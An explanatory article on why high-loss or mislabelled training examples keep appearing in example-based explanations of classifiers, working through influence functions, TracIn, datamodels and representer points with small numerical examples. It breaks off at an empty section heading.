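# How high-loss training examples distort example-based explanations of classifiers

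## Explaining a prediction by showing training examples

An example-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's prediction by showing a few of the examples the model learned from. If a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, labels a new photograph a fish, the explanation is a short list of the training photographs that most influenced that answer. In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) built a classifier that separates dogs from fish and collected such lists from four methods. With three of the four, the two training photographs that appeared most often were hard even for a person to classify, and they were repeatedly listed as explanations for predictions about unrelated images.

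The photographs come from a set that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, drew from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, with 900 training pictures per class. One of those pictures shows a dog and a fish together, and Koh and Liang's own classifier was less confident about it than about any other training picture. A picture like that does little to explain why the model recognised a goldfish. The explanation may still be accurate, if the odd photograph affected how the model classifies all fish. Alternatively, the method may overstate how widely the photograph affects predictions.

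The better-known explanations of a classifier's prediction highlight parts of the input, such as a heatmap that colours the words that weighed most in labelling a text message "spam". An example-based explanation instead consists of examples from the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, likewise separates finding the training examples that drive a prediction from finding the change to the input that would alter it. Koh and Liang go back to the training data because feature explanations take the finished model as given, while its parameters ultimately come from that data.

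In *AIDE*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) took a message that a classifier had correctly marked as spam and looked up the four most influential training messages. All four resembled one another and were labelled "spam". The researchers objected that this shows the user only that similar texts were labelled spam, not where the model's boundary between spam and non-spam lies.

Some example-based methods describe a whole model through a set of typical examples, but the ones relevant here explain one prediction at a time. The input whose prediction is being explained is the target (some papers say "explanandum"). The explainer gives every training example an influence score, which estimates how much that example changed the model's loss on the target, and returns the top few. Schoenegger and Roth (2026) point out in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* that the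 lists have to be short because nobody can read thousands of documents to understand one output. They tried lists of one to 25 examples; the dog and fish experiment used two, five and ten.

### Loss, gradient, embedding and leave-one-out retraining

Loss measures how badly a prediction fits the correct label. Classifiers commonly use the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to that label. If a photograph labelled "fish" gets a probability of 0.99 for fish, the loss is 0.01. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.3. Training adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, to reduce the average loss over the training set.

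The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter grew. Suppose a classifier has a single weight $\theta = 0.5$ and gives class +1 the probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta x})$, where $x$ is the input. For a training example with $x=2$ and the label +1, the probability is 0.73, the loss is 0.31, and the gradient is −0.54. The gradient is negative, so a larger $\theta$ would lower the loss. Gradient descent, the usual way of training, moves each parameter a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, $\theta$ rises to 0.554 and the loss on the example drops to 0.285.

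An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input on the way to its answer. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this by the angle between two embeddings. It is 1, the highest value, for (3, 1) and (6, 2), because the second is double the first, and 0 for (3, 1) and (−1, 3), which are at right angles. Nematov and colleagues used cosine similarity to judge how much an explanation's pictures resembled the target.

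With leave-one-out retraining, one trains the model again without a single example and looks at what changed. Take an even simpler model, one that predicts the same number for every input, with squared error as its loss. Trained on the values 2, 3 and 10, it settles on their average, 5. For a target whose true value is 3 the loss is $(5-3)^2=4$. Without the 10, the model settles on 2.5 and the loss falls to 0.25. In general, the leave-one-out influence of a training example $z$ on a target $t$ is

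$$\ell(t,\theta_{-z})-\ell(t,\theta),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $\theta$ stands for the parameters after ordinary training and $\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters after training without $z$. For the value 10 the result is 0.25 − 4 = −3.75, so its presence made the prediction for this target worse.

This quantity is among the easiest in this area to explain to a layperson, but also among the most computationally demanding. Scoring a training set of $n$ examples takes $n+1$ models (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*), or 1,801 for the dog and fish pictures. Each comparison also needs many repeats, because two training runs on the same data can give noticeably different predictions, and this noise can hide the effect of removing one photograph. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls the computation typically infeasible, so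 explanation methods estimate the effect instead.

### Three influence scores

Influence functions (IF) come from robust statistics, the study of how far stray observations can pull an estimate. Koh and Liang brought them to modern classifiers as a shortcut to leave-one-out retraining. Instead of deleting $z$, one gives it a tiny bit of extra weight in training and works out, by calculus, how the best parameters would shift. Deleting the example corresponds to a change in weight of $-1/n$, so the same rate of change, scaled, stands in for the deletion. With the sign chosen so that helpful examples score above zero, the result is

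$$I_{\text{IF}}(z,t)=\nabla\ell(t,\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta).$$

From right to left, $\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$ is the gradient on the training example, the direction in which that example pushes the parameters. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes its curvature. The same push moves the parameters much further where the loss is flat than where it curves steeply, because in steep directions the other examples hold the parameters in place. Multiplying by the inverse of $H$ converts the push into a shift in the parameters, and multiplying by the gradient on the target converts that shift into a change in the target's loss.

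In the averaging model, the target's gradient is 4, the gradient on the value 10 is −10 and the curvature is 2, which gives a score of −20. Dividing by the three training examples predicts that removing the 10 will change the target's loss by −6.7. The true change is −3.75, so the prediction has the right sign but is nearly twice as large as it should be. An error of this size is unsurprising because the approximation assumes a tiny change to the training data, and removing the 10 takes away a third of it.

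The explainer needs the final weights, the training data, and a way to compute gradients and work with the curvature of the loss. The Hessian describes this curvature, and for a model with a million parameters it has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid forming the matrix by approximating the product of its inverse with the target's gradient. Their derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that the model has reached it, but deep networks usually satisfy neither condition.

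TracIn (spelled "TraceIn" in some papers) doesn't use the Hessian. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from the effect of one training step. When a step of size $\eta$ uses the example $z$, the loss on the target falls by roughly $\eta$ times the product of their gradients. In the single-weight classifier, the step described above used an example with a gradient of −0.54. A target with $x=1$ and the label +1 has a gradient of −0.38, so its loss should fall by 0.1 × 0.54 × 0.38, or about 0.02, and it does fall from 0.47 to 0.45. If the target's label were −1, its gradient would be +0.62, and the same step would raise its loss by about 0.03.

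The full method would add up these amounts over every step that used $z$. That means replaying the whole of training, so in practice TracIn uses checkpoints, copies of the parameters saved along the way:

$$I_{\text{TracIn}}(z,t)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(\theta_i,z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_i,t),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the parameters at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the step size at that stage. Anyone who kept only the finished model has little to sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that relying on selected checkpoints may also cost accuracy, and it matters which ones they are. On handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step score better than the last checkpoint did. By the end the loss has flattened out and the gradients are small.

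TracIn also measures something slightly different from leave-one-out retraining. It measures how much an example contributed to the drop in the target's loss over the course of training. Garima and colleagues think this measure is better when the data contain near-copies. Deleting one of two identical photographs changes almost nothing, so leave-one-out retraining gives both a score near zero, even though the model may have learned a good deal from the pair.

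Datamodels take the expensive road. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, draw many random subsets of the training data, train a fresh model on each, and record how well each model does on the target. They then fit a linear formula that predicts the result from nothing but the list of which examples were in the subset:

$$\text{predicted result}(S')=w_0+\sum_{j} w_j\,\mathbf{1}[z_j\in S'].$$

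The term $\mathbf{1}[z_j\in S']$ is 1 if example $j$ is in the subset $S'$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ therefore estimates how including example $j$ changes the result for the target, and it serves as the example's score. A penalty on large weights pushes many of them to zero, since most training examples are expected to have no effect on a given target. Ilyas and colleagues chose to predict the margin, which is the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for a wrong one, so a positive weight means that the example helps.

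For CIFAR-10, a standard set with 50,000 small training pictures, they trained 300,000 models on random halves of the data. With heavily optimised code, one machine with eight graphics processors could train about 40,000 of these a day, so training them all would take about a week. The same models can then be used for every target. The method doesn't use gradients or any particular model's weights, so a datamodel describes what this training procedure tends to produce from this data, and the user's model may differ. Nematov and colleagues argue in the AIDE paper that this is the biggest problem for ambiguous targets, where models from the same procedure disagree.

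The fourth method in the dog and fish experiment, RelatIF (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020), divides an example's influence-function score by the size of the example's effect on the whole model.

### Supporters, opposers and the choice of ranking

All of these scores are signed. A supporter is a training example whose presence lowers the target's loss, and an opposer is one whose presence raises it. They are also called proponents and opponents, helpful and harmful examples, or excitatory and inhibitory examples. The sign convention varies between papers, so readers have to check it each time. Koh and Liang's original formula has a minus sign in front, which gives helpful examples scores below zero, while Barshan and colleagues reverse the sign.

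Supporters often share the target's label and opposers often have a different one, but there are exceptions. Koh and Liang found that some of the training images that most helped a network recognise a certain fish were of dogs, and in a test on handwritten digits, one training image of a 7 counted against the correct classification of another 7.

When the prediction is wrong, an example's score also depends on whether the loss is measured against the true label or the label the model chose. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text, uses the model's label, so a positive score means that the model would be less confident in its answer without the example. If a classifier calls a dog a fish, a training picture that pushed it towards "fish" is a supporter when the loss uses the model's label and an opposer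 when it uses the true one.

Which training examples count as "top" also depends on whether they are ranked by signed score or by absolute value. Suppose three examples score +5, +3 and −8 for some target, and the explanation shows two. Ranking by signed score returns the +5 and the +3, both supporters. Ranking by absolute value returns the −8 and the +5. Schoenegger and Roth test both rankings, as well as lists of only the most harmful examples. An ambiguous photograph that strongly opposes many targets will appear in many explanations under the absolute ranking and in none under the signed one, so two studies can report different amounts of repetition for the same scores.

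Nearly all of this work describes its models as black boxes, meaning that people find them hard to understand. Elsewhere, the term suggests a system that users can only query from outside. Koh and Liang use it for complicated models "whose predictions seem hard to explain", but their method reads the model's gradients directly. Influence functions, RelatIF and TracIn all need the model's weights and training data. Datamodels don't need the weights, but they need the training data and the means to train on it thousands of times. A customer who can only send inputs to a company's model and read its outputs cannot compute any of these scores.

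## What counts as a class outlier

Nematov and colleagues attribute the repeated photographs to class outliers, a term they define differently in three publications. In the paper on the dog and fish experiment, they call class outliers "training examples with high loss" and add that such examples partly show the characteristics of other classes. In their slides on the same work, they define a class outlier as an example that resembles one class but carries the label of another, or has an affinity to both, and they describe high loss as a consequence. Their definition in the AIDE paper doesn't mention loss. It covers mislabelled training examples and any example, training or target, that doesn't clearly belong to a class.

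Some photographs are class outliers under one of these definitions but not another. A correctly labelled fish in murky water may have a high loss without looking anything like a dog, so it fits the paper's definition but not the one in the slides. A dog labelled "fish" fits the definitions in the slides and the AIDE paper, but its loss can be close to zero if the network has memorized the label. Ambiguous targets are a separate issue, because a target isn't in the training data and no explainer can return it for other predictions. For the problem of repetition, it is useful to define a class outlier as a training example whose loss is high because it resembles a class other than its label or falls between classes. Nematov and colleagues set no threshold for the loss.

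### Residual and leverage

People also use "outlier" for an input with unusual features, and that is a separate property. Linear regression shows the difference most clearly. It fits a line to labelled points by making the squared residuals as small as possible, where a point's residual is its label minus the line's value there. A point's leverage is the amount by which the line rises at that point when its label rises by one. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the inputs, so points far from the rest have the most of it. Covert and Lee (2022), in *Instance explanations*, a set of lecture slides, give the formula that combines the two, Cook's distance, which measures how far the predictions move when one leaves point $i$ out:

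$$D_i=\frac{r_i^2}{d\,s^2}\times\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the residual, $h_i$ the leverage and $d$ the number of fitted parameters, which is two for a line. The term $s^2$ is the sum of the squared residuals divided by $n-d$, where $n$ is the number of points. The best line through the four points below is $y=x$.

| Point $(x, y)$ | Residual | Leverage | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
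| (1, 2) | 1 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| (2, 0) | −2 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| (3, 4) | 1 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| (10, 10) | 0 | 0.97 | 0 |

The point (2, 0) has the largest residual and a modest leverage. The point (10, 10) is far from the other inputs, so its leverage is almost 1, but it lies exactly on the line and deleting it changes nothing. Changing its label from 10 to 4 lowers the line's slope from 1 to 0.28, and the new line passes within 0.18 of the altered point. That point then has the smallest residual of the four and a Cook's distance of 4.9, more than ten times that of any other. So a badly wrong label can have almost no residual if the model changes enough to fit it.

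In a classifier, the gap between the predicted probability and the label serves as the residual, and the loss grows with this gap. An example with unusual features has something like leverage. A line drawing of a fish among photographs has unusual features but may still fit its label well.

Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, use probabilities to distinguish mislabelled examples from out-of-distribution ones. Mislabelling changes which label goes with an input but leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. An out-of-distribution example, such as a picture of a dog in a set of handwritten digits, has an input that the original source would not produce. They put atypical examples, which are rare but valid, in a third category because the remedy differs. One might filter out the dog picture but collect more digits like the atypical one. Their scheme has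 no category for a picture that belongs to two classes.

### What a high loss can mean

Suppose the dog and fish classifier gives each of four training photographs a probability of 0.1 for its label, which is a loss of 2.3. The first is a dog mislabelled "fish", and the second shows a dog and a fish together. The third is the only hairless dog in the collection and the fourth is a fish in murky water, both correctly labelled. All four have the same loss, although one label is wrong, one is arguable and two are right. With only two classes, a high loss always means a high probability for the other class, so the model treats all four photographs as resembling the other class. A person has to judge which of them actually do.

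Researchers have tried to separate such cases by recording how the model's answer develops during training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, noted the probability that a language model gave to each training example's label after every epoch, a full pass through the training data. They call the mean of these probabilities confidence and their standard deviation variability:

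$$\hat\mu_i=\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_{\theta^{(e)}}(y_i\mid x_i),\qquad \hat\sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_{\theta^{(e)}}(y_i\mid x_i)-\hat\mu_i\right)^2}.$$

The sums run over the $E$ epochs. If an example's probability is 0.1 in each of four epochs, its confidence is 0.1, its variability is 0, and it is "hard-to-learn". If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the confidence is 0.5, the variability is 0.4, and the example is "ambiguous". Both examples finish training with the same loss.

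Hard-to-learn examples are often mislabelled. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 sentences in which the model has to choose the right word for a blank. After retraining, the flipped examples had lower confidence, and some also had higher variability. The researchers then built a simple detector of wrong labels that used only confidence, ran it on the original data, and re-annotated 50 examples it flagged and 50 it did not. Of the flagged examples, 67% were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether one follows from the other, the shares were 76% and 4%.

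The name "ambiguous" is a little misleading, because it refers to examples on which the model keeps changing its answer. Swayamdipta and colleagues compared their measures with the agreement among people who had labelled the same SNLI pairs. Low model confidence often went with disagreement among the annotators, and variability added little once confidence was known. If the same is true of images, a photograph that people can't classify will probably be among the hard-to-learn examples, along with mislabelled ones.

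Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) distinguished rare examples from complex ones with a test described in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*. They trained a network on half of the data until it got every label right, then trained it on only the other half and noted when it started to misclassify examples from the first half for good. The network forgot the mislabelled examples quickly and the rare ones slowly, and it did not forget the complex ones. This makes sense because the second half contains many correctly labelled dogs that contradict the label of a mislabelled dog, but little that bears on a rare breed.

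On CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels flipped, the forgetting time separated wrong from right labels with an AUC of 0.94. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Measures taken during the first round of training scored between 0.58 and 0.90. Maini and colleagues flipped these labels at random, but people's mistakes aren't random. Seedat and colleagues note that someone is more likely to label a car "truck" than "dog", and that research on difficulty measures has mostly used random flips. A car labelled "truck" is much closer to what Nematov and colleagues mean by a class outlier.

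*Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients* (Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker, 2022) measures an image's difficulty by how much the model's sensitivity to its pixels varies during training. The method computes how strongly each pixel affects the model's raw score for the image's class at several checkpoints. It takes the standard deviation of each pixel's effect over the checkpoints, averages these over the pixels, and compares the result with other images of the same class. Pictures with cluttered backgrounds, odd camera angles or partly hidden objects tend to get high difficulty scores. These are largely correctly labelled but hard photographs, so a high difficulty score alone is weak evidence of a class outlier.

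Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly tried to extract more information from such training records. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) observes that the quality of these records is closely tied to how well the classifier performs, so the training settings are crucial for finding wrong labels.

In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes, during training on medical images. They show that a harmless mole labelled "melanoma" and a hard but correctly labelled mole can have almost indistinguishable entropy curves. To separate the two, they count entropy as positive in epochs where the prediction matches the label and negative where it doesn't, then add it up over training. The hard mole's value starts negative and turns positive, while the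 mislabelled mole's usually stays negative. However, a model that confidently contradicts a label adds very little to this sum. With two classes and a probability of 0.99 for the wrong one, the entropy is 0.06, compared with 0.69 for an even split.

### Difficult cases

A photograph showing both a dog and a fish is a class outlier because of its appearance, regardless of how the model classifies it. Its loss depends on how annotators labeled such pictures. Nematov and colleagues point out in the AIDE paper that annotators may follow a rule for images that contain both objects, and that the model can learn the rule. If they always chose "fish" and the training set held two hundred such pictures, the model could learn to classify them all correctly with low loss. With only a handful, it would have few examples from which to learn the rule.

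Pairs with opposite labels are different because the conflict is in the data. Suppose the same photograph appears twice, once as "dog" and once as "fish". The model has to give both copies the same probability $p$ of being a fish, and their combined loss, $-\ln p-\ln(1-p)$, is lowest at $p=0.5$. Each copy then has a loss of 0.69, and further training can't lower one loss without raising the other. With three copies labelled "fish" and one labelled "dog", the best $p$ is 0.75, which leaves each "fish" copy with a loss of 0.29 and the "dog" copy with 1.39. The minority copy becomes the outlier even if it is the only one with the right label. Similarly, when Nematov and colleagues planted a labelling rule in text messages and broke it in a minority of cases, the messages that broke the rule had high losses.

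If the two photographs differ slightly, the model can in principle fit both labels. Suppose the final layer is linear in the embedding, with $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$ for a raw score $s$. To give each photograph a probability of 0.99 for its own label, the layer needs raw scores that differ by 9.2. If the embeddings are only 0.01 apart, its weight vector must have a length of about 920, which a penalty on large weights or early stopping will normally prevent. A network that also trains its earlier layers can move the two embeddings apart instead.

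A correctly labelled picture of a rare breed is not a class outlier under the AIDE definition, because it is neither mislabelled nor ambiguous. It may still count as one by loss for part of training. Maini and colleagues imitated rare breeds by merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, another standard image set, into 20 broad classes, each with five subclasses of 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 pictures. How soon the network learned a picture depended on the size of its subclass. Pictures from small subclasses can therefore have high losses midway through training and low losses at the end, even when they are correctly labelled and unambiguous.

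A definition based on loss is hardest to apply to mislabelled images that a large network has memorised. A common test of memorisation, which Maini and colleagues credit to Feldman, is whether leaving an example out of training changes its predicted class. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how well loss separates wrong labels from right ones. They fine-tuned image networks on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labelled by human annotators, using the set of labels with the most mistakes (about 40%). After two epochs, the AUC was 0.98. After 40 epochs, one of the networks had fitted 99% of the wrong labels, and its AUC had fallen to 0.76. Across nine text settings with fully trained language models, the average AUC was 0.56, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

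The same thing happened to self-influence, the score that an example gets when it is its own target. Computed from the final image model, it had an AUC of 0.75. TracIn summed over five checkpoints still reached 0.93, because the sum includes stages at which the wrong labels had high losses. The final model also retains traces of the wrong label, though not in the size of the gradient. Li, Fan and colleagues divided out that size and checked whether the gradient's pattern across the parameters would fit better if the example had a different label, which gave an AUC of 0.97. Agarwal and colleagues shuffled 20% of the labels and trained to zero error, and found that the pixel-gradient scores of the shuffled images still differed from the rest. They report only that the difference is statistically significant, and with tens of thousands of images, even a small difference can be.

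Whether a training example is a class outlier depends on the model and the stage of training as well as on the example itself. In the CIFAR-10N experiment, many mislabelled pictures had high losses at epoch 2 but not at epoch 40, although the pictures and their labels had not changed. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that similar architectures produce similar-looking maps of a dataset, but that a given example may fall in a different region of each map. A list of outliers from one model may therefore not apply to another.

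For the dog and fish experiment, Nematov and colleagues took InceptionV3, a pretrained image network, and replaced its output layer with a few new layers for the two classes. For the spam messages, they added two layers to BERT, a pretrained language model. They don't report whether they also updated the pretrained layers. If those layers stayed frozen, the embeddings were fixed and the new layers had to tell an odd fish from a dog using existing features, so high losses could last to the end of training. But high losses weren't guaranteed even then, because an InceptionV3 embedding has 2,048 numbers, more than the 1,800 photographs. Even a linear layer could in principle fit every label, given enough training and no penalty on large weights. The photographs that appeared in the most explanations did usually have high losses, so the model hadn't memorised them. A network trained in full on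 the same photographs until it fitted every label might have no class outliers by loss.

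## Why one high-loss example scores highly for many predictions

Suppose the dog and fish classifier keeps its pretrained layers frozen and has a single new layer on top. Each photograph is represented by a fixed list of numbers, its features $x$, and training adjusts only one weight per number. The model is binary logistic regression, with raw score $s=\theta\cdot x$ and probability of "fish" $p=1/(1+e^{-s})$. Any influence score that uses its gradients has the training example's residual, the difference between its label and its predicted probability, as a factor. A class outlier has a large residual, which increases the size of its score for every target.

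### Residual times similarity

Let the label $y$ be 1 for a fish and 0 for a dog. As the raw score rises, the loss changes at the rate $p-y$. As the weights rise, the raw score changes at the rate $x$. Multiplying the two rates gives the gradient:

$$\nabla\ell=(p-y)\,x=r\,x.$$

The residual $r$ is negative for photographs labelled "fish" and positive for those labelled "dog". Its size is one minus the probability that the model gives to the label. The product of the gradients on a training example $z$ and a target $t$ is therefore

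$$\nabla\ell(z)\cdot\nabla\ell(t)=r_z\,r_t\,(x_z\cdot x_t).$$

If all feature lists have length one, the last factor is the cosine similarity between the two photographs.

An explainer ranks training examples for one target at a time. The target's residual multiplies all of their scores by the same number, so its size can't change the order. The explainer also multiplies each score by the training example's own residual, which differs between examples but is the same for every target.

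Suppose the target is a goldfish and two training photographs are both labelled "fish". The first is a typical goldfish, which the model predicts at 0.98, so its residual has size 0.02. Its similarity to the target is 0.9. Leaving out the target's residual, its score is 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. The second is a class outlier that looks more like a dog. The model gives "fish" a probability of 0.20, so the residual is 0.8. Its similarity to the target is only 0.3, but its score is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, about 13 times the typical goldfish's. The outlier would still score higher if its similarity were almost zero, at 0.03.

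| Target | Training photograph | Size of residual | Similarity | Score without target residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish | Typical goldfish | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| Goldfish | Class outlier | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Shark | Typical shark | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| Shark | Class outlier | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Dog | Typical dog | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 |
| Dog | Class outlier | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.40 |

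A shark looks quite different from a goldfish, and a different typical photograph matches it best. The outlier outscores that photograph too, by a factor of nine. In a small example with a straight boundary between two classes, Barshan and colleagues drew the region of inputs for which one outlier was the most influential training example. For every input outside that region, the most influential example was one of only five others, all with high loss.

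For the dog target, the sign changes because the target's residual is now positive and the outlier's is still negative. The outlier becomes an opposer, and its resemblance to a dog makes it a strong one. Its score of −0.40 would put it first in a list ranked by absolute value. Many networks set negative feature values to zero, so no two photographs can have a negative similarity. In these networks, a photograph labelled "fish" supports every fish target and opposes every dog target.

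The outlier scores higher than a typical goldfish only when the two are compared as single examples. If the training set contains 200 goldfish like the typical one, their scores add up to 3.6, 15 times the outlier's score. As a group they affect the prediction far more than the outlier does, but an explanation that shows only the top example includes none of them.

### Residual and loss

With two classes, the residual has size $1-e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss. The residual nearly equals the loss when the loss is small, but it can't exceed 1. An example with a loss of 4.6 has a residual of 0.99, while one with half that loss has a residual of 0.9. So a wildly wrong prediction gives a training example little more weight than a clearly wrong one. The outlier scores higher than other examples mostly because typical residuals are so small.

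In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) show that the same factor appears in deep networks. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output, times the derivative of the output with respect to the parameters. For a two-class network with one raw score, the first factor is again $p-y$, so the formula above still holds, with the sensitivity of the raw score to each parameter replacing the fixed features. They also prove that for several common losses with a single output, including squared error and the two-class loss used here, this first factor is always larger in magnitude when the loss is higher.

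With more than two classes, an example with a higher loss can have a shorter residual vector. Suppose the model gives one example a probability of 0.4 for its label and 0.6 for a single other class. It gives another example 0.3 for its label and spreads the rest evenly over seven classes. The second example has the higher loss, 1.20 against 0.92, but its residual vector is shorter, 0.75 against 0.85. A photograph that the model confuses with one other class thus gets more weight than its loss suggests.

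Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, derive the formula for any number of classes. The residual becomes a list with one entry per class, negative for the label and positive or zero elsewhere, and the gradient product is

$$(r_z\cdot r_t)\,(x_z\cdot x_t).$$

Two examples with the same label always have $r_z\cdot r_t\geq 0$, because their entries agree in sign. With different labels, the product can have either sign. Suppose the dog and fish classifier also has a bird class, and it gives the outlier labelled "fish" probabilities of 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for fish and 0.1 for bird. The outlier's residuals are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. A target bird that the model gives 0.9 for bird and 0.1 for dog has residuals of 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The product is 0.06, so the outlier supports the bird prediction. Training on the outlier made the model less likely to answer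 "dog", which is the only competing answer for this target. A photograph can therefore rank first in the explanation of a prediction even if it has a different label from the target and looks nothing like it.

### What the inverse Hessian adds

Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021), in *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics*, explain why the inverse Hessian in influence functions tends to favour outliers further. It divides each part of a gradient by the curvature in its direction, which enlarges the parts in flat directions. Few training examples cover these directions, but the gradients of unusual examples often lie in them, while those of typical examples lie in strongly curved ones. Flat directions are also common. Dawid and colleagues cite evidence that deep networks have few strongly curved directions, about one fewer than the number of classes.

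A case with two features shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the curvature along the common feature is 50 times that along the rare one, so the rare feature counts 50 times as much. The target has features (0.995, 0.1), the typical example (1, 0) and the outlier (0.6, 0.8), with residuals of 0.02 and 0.8 as before. With a plain gradient product, the outlier scores 27 times as high as the typical example. Including the curvature raises the outlier's similarity to the target to 0.6 × 0.995 + 50 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 4.6, and leaves the typical example's at 0.995, so the outlier scores 185 times as high.

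If the target's second feature were −0.1 instead, the outlier's weighted similarity would be −3.4. The outlier would then strongly oppose a target with its own label, and if it were labelled "dog", it would be the strongest supporter of a fish. So the inverse Hessian can change a score's sign as well as its size. It gives the outlier no extra weight when the target lacks the rare feature.

In practice, explainers add a small number, called damping, to every curvature so that the inverse exists. If damping reduces the factor of 50 to 9, the outlier's lead falls from 185 to 53. Hammoudeh and Lowd note in their survey of influence methods that damping is hard to choose because there may be no correct answer to compare with. Two users with the same model and data may therefore choose different values and see the same outlier in different numbers of explanations.

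### TracIn and the stages of training

An example that the model never learns contributes a large residual at every checkpoint in TracIn's sum. Typical examples' residuals fall during training, so the gap between them and the outliers widens. The target's residual also falls. It still can't affect the ranking at any one checkpoint, but it gives early checkpoints the most weight in the sum.

The table below shows the contributions for similarities of 0.9 and 0.3, with fixed features, equal step sizes, and the same residuals for the target and the typical example.

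| Checkpoint | Target and typical residual | Outlier residual | Typical contribution | Outlier contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.036 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.009 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |

Over all five checkpoints, the typical example scores 0.27 and the outlier 0.16. Without the first checkpoint, the outlier scores 0.083 and the typical example 0.048, and at the last checkpoint alone the outlier's score is 13 times as high, as before. How often TracIn returns class outliers should therefore depend a good deal on when the checkpoints were saved. Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey reports a finding from the original TracIn work that a few checkpoints at which the target's loss changes a lot generally work better than many evenly spaced ones. Here, choosing checkpoints that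 way would also favour the typical example, because the target's loss drops most near the beginning.

### Representer points

Representer points, which the survey credits to Yeh and colleagues, include the residual explicitly. The method applies to a linear model trained with a penalty on large weights. At the minimum of $\frac1n\sum_i\ell_i+\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$ the gradient is zero, so

$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i\,x_i+\lambda\theta=0,\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \theta=-\frac{1}{\lambda n}\sum_i r_i\,x_i.$$

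The weights are a sum of the training features, each multiplied by its residual. Taking the product with the target's features splits the raw score into one part per training example:

$$\theta\cdot x_t=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(x_i\cdot x_t),\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{r_i}{\lambda n}.$$

The influence score of example $i$ is its part of the model's output. It contains the same training residual and similarity as the gradient product but no target residual, so the class outlier again scores 13 times as high as the typical goldfish. The scores add up exactly to the output, and in that sense the outlier's share is real. But the sum only describes how the trained weights were built from the data. Subtracting the outlier's score doesn't give the output of a model trained without the outlier, because the other examples' residuals would change too.

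For a deep network, the method treats all layers except the last as fixed and trains the last one until it converges. It is very fast because it needs only embeddings and residuals. According to the survey, when the loss dominates the scores, all targets of the same class get nearly identical lists of top-scoring training examples.

### Why datamodels need a different account

The factorisation doesn't apply to datamodels, because they don't use gradients. A training example gets a large datamodel weight for many targets only if it moves the decision boundary of the models trained on random subsets.

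A simple classifier might put each photograph on a line and set the boundary halfway between the average dog and the average fish. If the dogs lie at 1, 2 and 3 and the fish at 7, 8 and 9, the boundary is at 5. Adding another fish at 8 changes nothing. Adding a photograph at 2 with the label "fish" pulls the fish average down to 6.5 and the boundary to 4.25. Every fish target is now 0.75 further from the boundary on the correct side, and every dog target is 0.75 closer to it. A datamodel of this classifier would give that photograph a positive weight for all fish and a negative weight for all dogs.

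Redundancy also lowers the scores of typical examples relative to the outlier's. A random half of the data nearly always contains some typical goldfish, so one more makes little difference, but no other example replaces the outlier when it is absent. However, a flexible network may bend its boundary only around the outlier and barely change its predictions for distant targets. The outlier's weights would then be large for a few targets and close to zero for the rest. An example should therefore influence many predictions only if it moves the boundary over a wide area.

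### Testing the top example

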